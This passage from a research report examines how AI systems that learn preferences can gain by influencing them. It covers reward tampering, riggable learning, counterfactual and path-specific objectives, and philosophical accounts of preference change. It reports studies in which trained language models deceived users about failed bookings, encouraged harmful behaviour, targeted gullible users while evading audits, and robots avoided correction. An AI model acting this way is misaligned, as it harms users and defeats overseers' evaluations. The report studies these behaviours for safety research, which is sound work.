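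Another comment replaced heroin with a sock. Someone who receives one sock may well want a second, and giving them the first seems harmless, although the formal structure is the same as in the heroin case. The model thus needs a further assumption about which changes in behaviour count as corrupting a preference.

The objection about scale seems to show that the model doesn't predict, in general, that the AI would force people to take heroin. But the AI still wouldn't be safe, because how it treats people would then depend on a constant that can't be inferred from behaviour.

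### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Unlike the AI in the heroin model, some systems can influence their own estimates in a direction they favour. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while maximising it. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after every possible history of actions and observations.

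A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not choose. In symbols, where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible worlds:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

A learning process is unriggable if nothing the system does can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over everything it might observe. Otherwise, the process is riggable, and the system can push its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

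Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer that parent gives. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

- If the parents are certain to agree, and each career is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
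- If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask. But it is influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on whom the child asks, so no fact settles it in advance.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child gets 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father.

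Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet the child would have been better off by 1 without that penalty, whether as a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, some way of swapping or rescaling its reward functions makes the best policy do it.

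Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Conversely, for any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, using a large enough set of possible worlds.

Unriggability is similar to the average-posterior rule, but it applies to the system's estimate instead of the user's belief. It isn't enough to prevent influence either. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a system plays white or black at chess, with a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the system can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is a half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the system will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

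The pottery assistant faces a riggable process if it asks users at the end of the year what they like and measures its success by how well it can satisfy the preferences they report. Suppose again that months of encouragement would raise the number of users who love pottery from 30 in 100 to 65. If the assistant gives everyone the evening they end up preferring, encouragement raises its expected score per evening from 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 to 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825. The assistant gains 0.175 by changing θ, whether or not the users would have agreed to the change.

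Armstrong and colleagues propose using counterfactuals to remove such gains. If we tell a system to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched the system on, writing its own no longer helps. We could similarly score the pottery assistant by what users would have said without any encouragement. It would then score 0.65 whether or not it encouraged them, but if it did, it would still send the 35 converts swimming.

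A small grid world based on the career example tests the idea. The robot can ask either parent, collect money (the banker's reward) or collect a stethoscope (the doctor's), and it loses 0.1 reward per move. The father is closer than the mother. The ordinary robot treats the answer of the first parent it asks as correct, while the counterfactual robot always treats the mother's answer as correct. The table shows both robots' rewards, scored by the mother's answer.

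| What the robot expects | Ordinary robot | Its reward | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother to hear an answer it could predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

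In the second case, the robot could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward function changes only when the robot hears them say it. If the robot avoids them, its reward function still gives half its weight to "banker", and the robot expects a score of 4.9.

Uninfluenceable learning protects a system's estimate of a person's preferences, but the system may still harm the person. The AI in the heroin model learns in an uninfluenceable way, because it treats the person's utility function as settled before it acts, and it still forces heroin on her. Uninfluenceable learning is also hard to achieve in practice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running.

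### Following the path from action to reward

Causal influence diagrams, such as the one linking the assistant's recommendation to its commission, can rule out incentives but cannot prove that they exist. If a variable isn't on any path from a system's decision to its reward, the system has no incentive to influence it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on such a path.

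Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to compare ways of building a system whose reward function the user can update. They distinguish the intended reward function, which captures what the user wants, from the implemented one, which the system actually uses. In their example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its implemented reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary robot sets both to +1 and collects everything, because of this path:

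action → implemented reward function → reward

One way to remove the path is current-reward optimisation, in which the system evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function. If its plans account for how a later update would change its behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the update, so the robot avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, the robot neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it.

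Direct learning, which includes assistance games, drops the implemented reward function. The system tries to maximise the intended one and treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the system's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. That could still be unpleasant for the user, for example if the system interrogated her. Because the system never observes the intended rewards, its designers have to specify how preferences show up in behaviour, and the heroin model shows what can happen if they get this wrong.

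Counterfactual rewards use the reward function the user would have given the system if it had followed some safe policy. Here too, the system's only reason to influence the implemented reward function is to get better information, in this case about what the user would have chosen.

All of these results assume that the intended reward function is fixed. A forum post redraws the diagrams for a person whose beliefs about what she wants can change, in what its author calls a rough sketch without experiments. The sketch uses a single node for her beliefs and the intended reward function, so it does not separate a change in her beliefs about θ from a change in θ. Adding an arrow from the system's action to that node changes the results for most of the designs.

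Suppose the user set up her assistant when she preferred swimming. If it uses current-reward optimisation and foresees updates, there is now a path through her mind:

action → her beliefs → updated reward function → later actions → reward by its present standard

An assistant that accounts for future updates to its reward function can gain by keeping a user from discovering pottery, because if she discovered it, she would tell the assistant to book classes instead. An assistant that ignores future updates has no such incentive, but its plans may go badly wrong when the reward function changes.

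With direct learning, the path is shorter:

action → what she wants → reward

The assistant can now increase its reward by making her want things that are easy to provide, which is how it gains 0.175 from encouraging people to love pottery. Its goal of serving her true preferences does not protect her, because it can change those preferences.

Counterfactual rewards still remove the incentive to change her, but the assistant has to predict how her beliefs would have developed under the safe policy. According to the sketch, this would probably be impractical. To choose a safe policy, the designers would have to know which questions they could ask her without unduly influencing her, and they could then ask those questions themselves.

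Another proposal in the sketch is to use a person's feedback only to train a new system. The assistant that influenced her would then gain nothing from her later ratings. The drawback is that, unlike the robot in an assistance game, it could not learn from her during a conversation.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to keep a system from gaining reward by influencing preferences. They divide the world into a delicate part and a robust part. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The system scores each action by the reward it would bring if the robust part responded to that action but the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour.

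In the first example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If we treat the person's position as delicate, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because the calculation starts from where the person is now.

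The designers still have to decide how the delicate part would have developed. They can simulate it under a default policy, predict it from past trends, or hold it fixed. The simplest version of counterfactual rewards is a special case of the same method. No experiment can measure the quantity the system should maximise, except for effects within a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

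Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. An ordinary recommender gradually attracted predictable users and made them more predictable. Treating preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because users kept seeing the same topics.

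Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and accept that it is hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences might satisfy it, since these already withstand pressure from many sides, but tastes acquired by exposure, as in their simulation, do not.

The method also requires designers to separate the beliefs they want to protect from the rest. An assistant should be free to tell the user that the pool is closed, but perhaps it should not gain from persuading her that she would love pottery. A single recommendation can change both kinds of belief. According to the forum sketch, beliefs are probably too closely connected to divide cleanly.

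Protecting all her beliefs about θ would also have a drawback. Suppose the assistant's score is her total enjoyment over ten evenings, and one class would reveal θ. When the assistant considers offering her that class, it has to calculate as if her probability for θ = 1 would stay at 0.3 afterwards. On that assumption, she would return to the pool whatever the class was like, so the plan seems to be worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8, against 5.0 for swimming on all ten evenings. The assistant doesn't offer the class, although the plan is really worth 6.15 to her. The path that would let an assistant gain by misleading her also gives the robot in the assistive bandit a reason to help her explore.

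### What happens when models train on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would teach a language model to act on an incentive to influence people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

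The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When simulated users told it about urges towards drug use or violence and rewarded supportive replies, it encouraged them. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or suggested the trip was a bad idea. The user could not see the error, so these replies got better ratings than truthful ones.

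In one setting, which resembles the pottery case, a simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks for advice. If the user goes ahead, they have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Its reward depended on their choice and their experience, though nobody had told it to change either. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. Because the good experiences were built into the simulation, it shows that a model can learn to influence people's choices, but not that it can change what they enjoy.

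In another test, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details, such as a hint that someone was gullible, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. It learned to target them even when the details did not mention gullibility. An auditor who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change.

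Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, although the examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking case, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

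Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This could mean that it was planning to manipulate people, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, the model's replies could affect the ratings it received.

The experiment had no real users, partly because exposing people to such models repeatedly would have been costly and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users would have to give ratings like those in the experiment for the problem to arise. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Exploratory runs with longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not produce significantly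 more harmful behaviour, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

More recent work has made simulated users more realistic. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe growing evidence that language models can improve by training with simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds its simulator from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. The simulator uses a person's history to predict whether they will like, share, save or dislike a new item and what comment they might leave. A system that trains on such predictions has the same kind of incentive as the model in the 2024 experiment, and it could exploit weaknesses found in real people's behaviour.

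*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised systems could slowly shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, which it calls "preference laundering". It still supports learning individual preferences. The warning is based on argument rather than experiment, but it describes the gain that the diagrams show once a system can change what people want.

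*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative tactics separately from how much they change people's beliefs and decisions, some of which have real stakes. The experiments don't test whether training on user feedback causes the manipulation. Researchers could test this by taking both measurements before and after such training. They would also have to follow people for long enough to see whether their tastes had changed or only their beliefs about their tastes.

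## Are preferences learned, changed or formed?

Suppose that over a year, many of an assistant's users switch from swimming on Thursdays to pottery. They may have learned that they had liked pottery all along, or their tastes may have changed. They may also have had no settled view of pottery until the assistant asked about it, and formed a preference during the conversation. Adaptive utility allows only for learning, because Houlding takes the preference parameter θ to be fixed from the start. If he is wrong, it may make no sense to say that an assistant misled a user about what she prefers.

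### Models in which θ moves

In theories of evolving utility, a person's tastes can change simply because time passes. Houlding reviews three such theories. In Witsenhausen's, a person accepts that her preferences may change but chooses as if they won't. Before each new decision, she reassesses her preferences and again assumes they will last. She needs no theory of how tastes change, but she may make early commitments that are hard to undo.

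White tries to predict the change instead. He represents a person's preferences as the weights she puts on different features of her options, and lets those weights change between decisions. He considers cases where the weights change in whatever way gives her the most utility, in whatever way gives her the least, or at random.

These assumptions can lead to different choices. Suppose the pool sells a pass for two evenings. The pass saves the user money worth 0.05 but commits her to swimming on both. A swim is worth 0.5 to her. Pottery is worth 0.3 to her this week, and next week it will be worth either 0.3 or 0.7. If she pays each week instead, she can choose whichever activity she prefers that week.

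| Assumption about next week | Value of the pass | Value of paying each week |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes stay the same (Witsenhausen) | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| They change in the best way for her (White) | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| They change in the worst way for her (White) | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Both values are equally likely (White) | 1.05 | 1.10 |

She should buy the pass if she expects her tastes to stay the same or change for the worse, and otherwise pay each week. This calculation is valid only if 0.7 means the same on next week's scale as on this week's.

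Meyer's theory adds a parameter that changes at random, with known probabilities, as outside events occur. Those events don't depend on what the person has consumed, because Meyer represents the effects of past consumption separately. As Houlding describes them, none of the three theories includes anyone who changes the person's tastes on purpose, and none lets her beliefs about her tastes affect the tastes themselves.

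Houlding doesn't claim that a fixed θ fits every case. Cyert and DeGroot offered fads as evidence that people learn about their preferences, but Houlding replies that fads more probably come from changes in what people like, and that a theory of evolving utility would describe fads better.

### Could tastes be stable after all?

Some economists would explain even fads without any change in tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. They accept that nobody can prove this assumption directly, but defend it as a research strategy. It leads economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes, instead of settling for a change in tastes as the explanation.

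Stigler and Becker treat what people buy as inputs for producing the things they value. A listener combines a concert ticket with her time and skill to produce "music appreciation", which she values for itself. Listening also builds up her skill, which they call consumption capital. Each later hour then produces more appreciation, so the same amount of appreciation takes less of her time and she consumes more of it. In their model she has always valued appreciation equally and has become better at producing it, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for music.

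The pottery user could change in the same way. Suppose she values the satisfaction of making things, and an evening of pottery gives her 0.3 units of it as a beginner. If practice raises this to 0.6, she will switch from swimming to pottery, although she values each unit of satisfaction as much as before.

Stigler and Becker suppose that heroin users want euphoria and that past euphoria makes it harder to produce more. If demand for euphoria hardly falls as its cost rises, an addict uses more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria from it.

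They treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied". If a class costs £12 and the user expects 0.3 units of satisfaction from it, each unit costs her £40. If an advertisement persuades her to expect 0.6 units, the price per unit falls to £20 and she buys more, though her tastes haven't changed. On this account, the assistant that falsely recommended pottery to everyone changed no one's tastes. That seems right, but a true recommendation lowers the perceived price in the same way, so the account can't be used to determine which of the two served her.

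Strohmaier and Messerli argue that tastes do sometimes change. They distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental ones, which don't. If the user prefers a pottery class only because she wants to make friends and thinks the class is sociable, learning that nobody talks there will change that derived preference but not her desire for friends. Preference change in the strict sense would have to affect a fundamental preference.

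Their main evidence is biological. If preferences are states of the brain and heroin alters the brain, it would be surprising if heroin never altered a fundamental preference. They expect growing up and pregnancy to alter such preferences too. They also doubt that assuming stable tastes makes explanations simpler, since Stigler and Becker have to add euphoria, its effect on later euphoria and an inelastic demand for it. But they warn that it is also easy to explain every puzzle by a change in tastes. For example, someone who gives up shoulder pads may have wanted to stand out all along, as Stigler and Becker suggest.

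Information can also change a fundamental preference. In one of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, a sociable person gets a letter about the death of someone they love and no longer enjoys company. The news changed the person, but it gave them no reason to think that parties are worse than they seemed. So even if an assistant only told a user something, it may have changed more than her beliefs about θ.

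### Changing which reasons a person attends to

A person's preferences can also change because she starts to think about a different feature of her options. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe each option by its properties. At any time, only some properties are "motivationally salient", meaning that she bases her preferences on them. A weighing relation ranks the possible combinations of properties and stays fixed while the set of salient properties changes.

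In their example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one. She has learned nothing new about the cakes, and her weighing relation is the same.

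Dietrich and List derive this structure from two conditions. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither has becomes salient. If the intersection of any two possible sets of salient properties is also a possible set, her preferences meet both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation can produce them all.

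Suppose the user ranks "creative" above "healthy", and that pottery is creative while swimming is healthy. As long as she thinks only about her health, she swims. The assistant then asks whether she would like to do something creative, and now that both properties are salient, she prefers pottery. She already knew that pottery was creative, so the question gave her no evidence about it. The question changed θ if θ stands for her ranking of pottery and swimming, but not if θ stands for her weighing relation over properties.

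The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the model resembles multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that treats an option as a list of the attributes that matter. The new model also allows the list to change. Dietrich and List develop this idea in two papers. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) treats the salient properties as the person's motivating reasons, and *A model of non-informational preference change* covers changes due to experience or psychological shifts.

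One could fairly worry that such a model can explain anything, since we could attribute any reversal to a shift in attention. Dietrich and List reply that it makes testable predictions once we add a hypothesis about the person. For example, if at most three properties can be salient to her at once, she can sort her options into at most eight levels of preference, because three properties can be present or absent in only eight combinations. To test whether the assistant's question worked by shifting attention, we would likewise need to say in advance which questions make which properties salient.

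The account explains less about where the weighing relation comes from. Strohmaier and Messerli note that it doesn't cover people who acquire a preference between two options after having none.

### The same choices from learning and from change

A user who learns about a fixed θ can make the same choices as a user whose θ changes. Suppose a friend takes the user to a free pottery class before the second Thursday and another before the third, and the user enjoys both. Each Thursday, she chooses swimming or pottery, whichever seems better at the time, without thinking ahead. She swims on the first two Thursdays and goes to pottery on the third.

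In the first explanation, θ has been 1 throughout and she is learning this. As with the hour of kneading clay, she has a 0.8 probability of enjoying a class if θ = 1 and 0.4 if θ = 0. In the second explanation, she always knows exactly how much she likes pottery, and each class makes her like it more.

| Thursday | Her choice | Learning: her probability that θ = 1 | Change: how much she likes pottery |
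|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swimming | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Swimming | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Pottery | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On each Thursday, pottery has the same value to her under both explanations, so asking what she would pay for a class wouldn't help us choose between them.

One test is whether she would pay for information. Suppose that before the second Thursday someone offers to tell her θ. If she is learning, the information raises the expected value of her evening from 0.5 to 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, so it is worth up to 0.23 to her. If she already knows how much she likes pottery, it is worth nothing. We would have to rule out that she wants the information for its own sake, as in self-signalling.

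A record of how much she enjoys each class would also help. If θ has always been 1, her chance of enjoying a class has stayed at 0.8, whereas it should rise if her taste is growing. Two good evenings fit either pattern, but a record of thirty classes might distinguish them. Stigler and Becker would attribute a rise to skill, so the researcher should also ask how much she enjoys parts of the class that need no skill, such as handling wet clay.

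Dietrich and List's work suggests a third test. They list what someone must assume to claim that every apparent change in preferences is really learning. The person whose preferences seem to change must have given every relevant possibility a probability above zero beforehand, and her later probabilities must follow from the earlier ones by Bayes' rule. She must also be dynamically consistent, so she has no reason to stop herself from acting on what she will later prefer. But people do sometimes stop themselves, as an alcoholic may when he stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

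If the user buys a non-refundable swimming pass to keep herself from taking up pottery, she probably expects to do more than learn about her tastes. She might expect her preferences to change, but she might also expect the assistant to deceive her. If she doesn't commit herself in advance, she may still expect her preferences to change in a way she welcomes.

Comparing groups of users avoids some of these difficulties. With the numbers above, about 30 users in 100 would enjoy both free classes and choose pottery on the third Thursday. If 60 did, either they had started out too pessimistic about pottery or the classes had changed their tastes. A second group could get equally good information without practice, for example from a system that accurately predicts people's enjoyment. If far more people end up liking pottery in the group that practises, learning alone can't explain the difference.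 The difficulty is finding information that tells people as much about whether they would enjoy pottery as trying it does.

### When the person may also reason badly

Each of these tests assumes something about how the user thinks. If she turns down an offer to learn θ, she may already know it, or she may not see how useful the answer would be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can settle this kind of question.

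They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule by which she turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π, which states what she would do in every situation, is then:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the policy π perfectly and wants to work out the planner p and the reward function R. For any reward function, some planner yields the observed policy. For example, suppose we know that the user chooses to swim whenever the pool is open. The table gives three explanations of this choice, which correspond to three that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy.

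| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She does what she most wants | She prefers swimming |
| She does what she least wants | She prefers pottery |
| She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | She has no preferences |

The last two explanations are absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once a program contains her policy, it needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three. A realistic account of her tastes and biases needs a longer program, because it must also specify which parts of her behaviour come from her tastes and which from her biases. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

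These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the results hold for reasonable languages, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

Whatever an assistant does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the user's behaviour. To rule out such reward functions, its designers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people don't usually aim for what they like least. Designers can't get these assumptions from observation, but people must share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

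This extends the lesson of the heroin model. An AI that drops the assumption that people always act on their preferences needs another assumption in its place. The researcher with the pottery diary also needs one, namely that the user's reports of enjoyment are roughly accurate.

### A belief that makes itself true

So far, her beliefs about θ have either tracked it or missed it. They could also change it. The following example is this report's own. Let θ now be a degree of liking between 0 and 1, so that an evening of pottery is worth θ to the user, and let b be how much she believes she likes it. In each round, which consists of one class and a talk with the assistant, her liking moves a quarter of the way towards her belief:

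new θ = θ + ¼ × (b − θ)

Her liking for pottery starts at 0.2, and swimming is worth 0.5. The assistant tells her that she prefers pottery to swimming, and repeats this often enough to hold b at 0.8.

| Round | θ before | θ after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The assistant's statement was false at first but is true after three rounds. The user's choices don't show this change, because with b at 0.8 she goes to pottery from the first evening.

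The result of an audit now depends on when it is done. Suppose 100 users start at 0.2 and hear the same statement. An auditor would find the statement false for all 100 on the first day but true for all 100 after the third round. An assistant could therefore be judged perfectly accurate because it changed its users until they fit its claims.

The users are worse off at first. Over three evenings, pottery gives each of them 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.46 = 1.01, compared with 1.50 from swimming. If we value each evening by how much they like it at the time, pottery's total passes swimming's by the end of the seventh evening.

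The statement doesn't always come true. Her liking can never exceed her belief, so the assistant has to hold b above 0.5. With b held at 0.6, the statement takes five rounds to come true. The assistant also has to keep repeating it. Suppose it speaks only once, and that in each round her liking moves a quarter of the way towards her belief while her belief moves halfway towards her liking. The two then meet at 0.4, and she goes back to the pool. Even a first belief of 1 would leave her at about 0.47, because at these rates experience corrects her belief before her liking can reach 0.5.

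We chose the rates for illustration, and real tastes may follow beliefs more slowly or not at all. But if tastes follow beliefs to any extent, Bayes' rule is no longer enough to work out what the user should believe about her tastes. Her belief and her liking stop changing once they are equal. She would be right to believe that she likes pottery at 0.2 if she had always believed it, and she would eventually be right to believe 0.8 if she kept believing it. She can still find out how much she likes pottery now, but that doesn't determine which of these lasting beliefs she should have.

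### Experiences that no one can value in advance

A person can use adaptive utility only if she can say how good an option would be under each value of θ. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't do this for some of their most important choices. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can't know what they are like until she has had them. Some are personally transformative, meaning that they change what she cares about. Having a child may be both. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Those who have accepted say it is wonderful, but no human can know what it is like for them.

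Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can be uncertain about the utilities themselves and average over them, as in adaptive utility. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like, for example from the reports of people similar to us.

Paul worries that a person who relies on such reports would no longer be choosing by her own sense of what her life would be like. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like. In the pottery example, if discovery is worth 0.25 to the user whatever she finds, the first class is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and she goes. An assistant that took her enrolment as a sign that she expected to love pottery would be wrong.

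The replies seem to work when the only problem is that she hasn't had the experience. She can still compare θ = 1 with her best evenings, and other people's reports can help her judge how likely it is. The replies are weaker if she can't list the possibilities. After a year of pottery, she might value a kind of quiet concentration she had never thought of wanting. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a possibility she never considered.

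She could add another value of θ for "something I haven't thought of". Strohmaier and Messerli describe a rule of Richard Bradley's under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If she gives the new value a probability of 0.1, θ = 1 falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and θ = 0 from 0.7 to 0.63. Suppose that pottery would be worth somewhere between 0 and 1 under the new value. The class is then worth between 0.27 and 0.37, and she should still swim. But if she gives the new value a probability of 0.4, the class is worth anything from 0.18 to 0.58, and the model no longer determines what she should do. Adding the new value therefore works only if the possibilities she can't foresee are improbable. For becoming a vampire they surely aren't, and it would also be arbitrary to assume that the experience could be worth at most 1.

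Personal transformation raises a different problem, because θ itself changes. If we gave θ a separate value for each evening, any record of choices would fit. For example, if she swims, goes to pottery and swims again, we could say that θ was 0, then 1, then 0. We learn nothing about her from a model that fits every record. The model becomes useful only if we add a rule for how θ changes. In the quarter-way example, the rule meant that a liking of 0.2 could not pass 0.5 in fewer than three rounds with b at 0.8.

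### Preferences that are not yet settled

A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Strohmaier and Messerli describe two ways of representing this. Sven Ove Hansson represents a person's preferences as a set of rankings, and she prefers one option to another only if every ranking agrees. Bradley imagines her as a group of "avatars", each with complete preferences, who may disagree. When she forms a preference, she loses the avatars that disagree with it.

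An unsettled user has both rankings, and no fact about her yet favours either. Her state resembles uncertainty about θ, except that an uncertain user has one actual value of θ and doesn't know which it is.

A small bonus can distinguish uncertainty from unsettled preferences. Suppose she is uncertain and gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.5, so that swimming and pottery are both worth 0.5 to her. If the pool offers a free coffee worth 0.05, she will swim. Suppose instead that she is unsettled between a ranking that puts pottery at 1 and one that puts it at 0. The coffee raises the swim to 0.55, but pottery is still higher in one ranking and swimming in the other, so she is as unsettled as before. Someone who finds coffee unimportant might hesitate too, so the bonus has to be something she clearly wants.

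Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually train language models on people's choices between two answers, without giving them the option of saying they can't choose. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two answers, will then model her as imperfectly rational. They also cite an earlier result that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is confident about what she wants and thinks that she chooses badly. Asking people to choose when they can't may therefore give a system a bad reason to overrule them.

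Unsettled preferences are also easy to influence. The forum post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which Americans' answers depended on the order of two questions. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent agreed, and 66 per cent then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When they asked about American journalists first, 90 per cent agreed, and 73 per cent then agreed about communist journalists.

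The post argues that most of these people had some attachment to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question brought out one more than the other. It also argues that we shouldn't ask which answers gave their real values. Dietrich and List's account, in which the weighing relation stays fixed and the salient properties differ, would also fit the same facts. Both explanations predict that the order of the questions will matter, so we can't use the order effect to decide which is right.

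Suppose the user is unsettled in this way. She settles on swimming if the assistant first asks about exercise, and on pottery if it first asks about making things. The assistant can choose the question that earns it a commission without saying anything false. We can't object that it misled her about her true preference, because she didn't have one.

We could enlarge θ so that it records what she would settle on after each question. This larger θ exists before the conversation, and an assistant could learn it and predict her choice perfectly. But it gives one ranking for each question, as the two-part preference in the heroin model gave one for each thing the AI might do. The model therefore no longer contains a single true preference against which we could judge advice, and someone has to decide which question should count. The forum post makes a similar point by answering "do you want it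 to?" to the question of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values.

A user whose preferences are unsettled about some things can still have settled preferences about others. If every ranking in her set puts a class with no teacher and no clay below an evening at the pool, she prefers the pool to that class. An assistant that sends her to the class acts against her preferences, whichever question it asked first.

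## Do people's preferences behave as the models assume?

Adaptive utility makes three assumptions that experiments can check: a person has a settled preference parameter θ, her beliefs about θ affect what she chooses, and θ stays the same when those beliefs are false. The pottery user fits all three because we built her that way, but real people often don't. In experiments, people put very different prices on the same keyboard depending on an arbitrary number they have just considered, see themselves differently after an advertisement, and move towards a political position because someone has convinced them that they already held it.

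### Prices that depend on an arbitrary number

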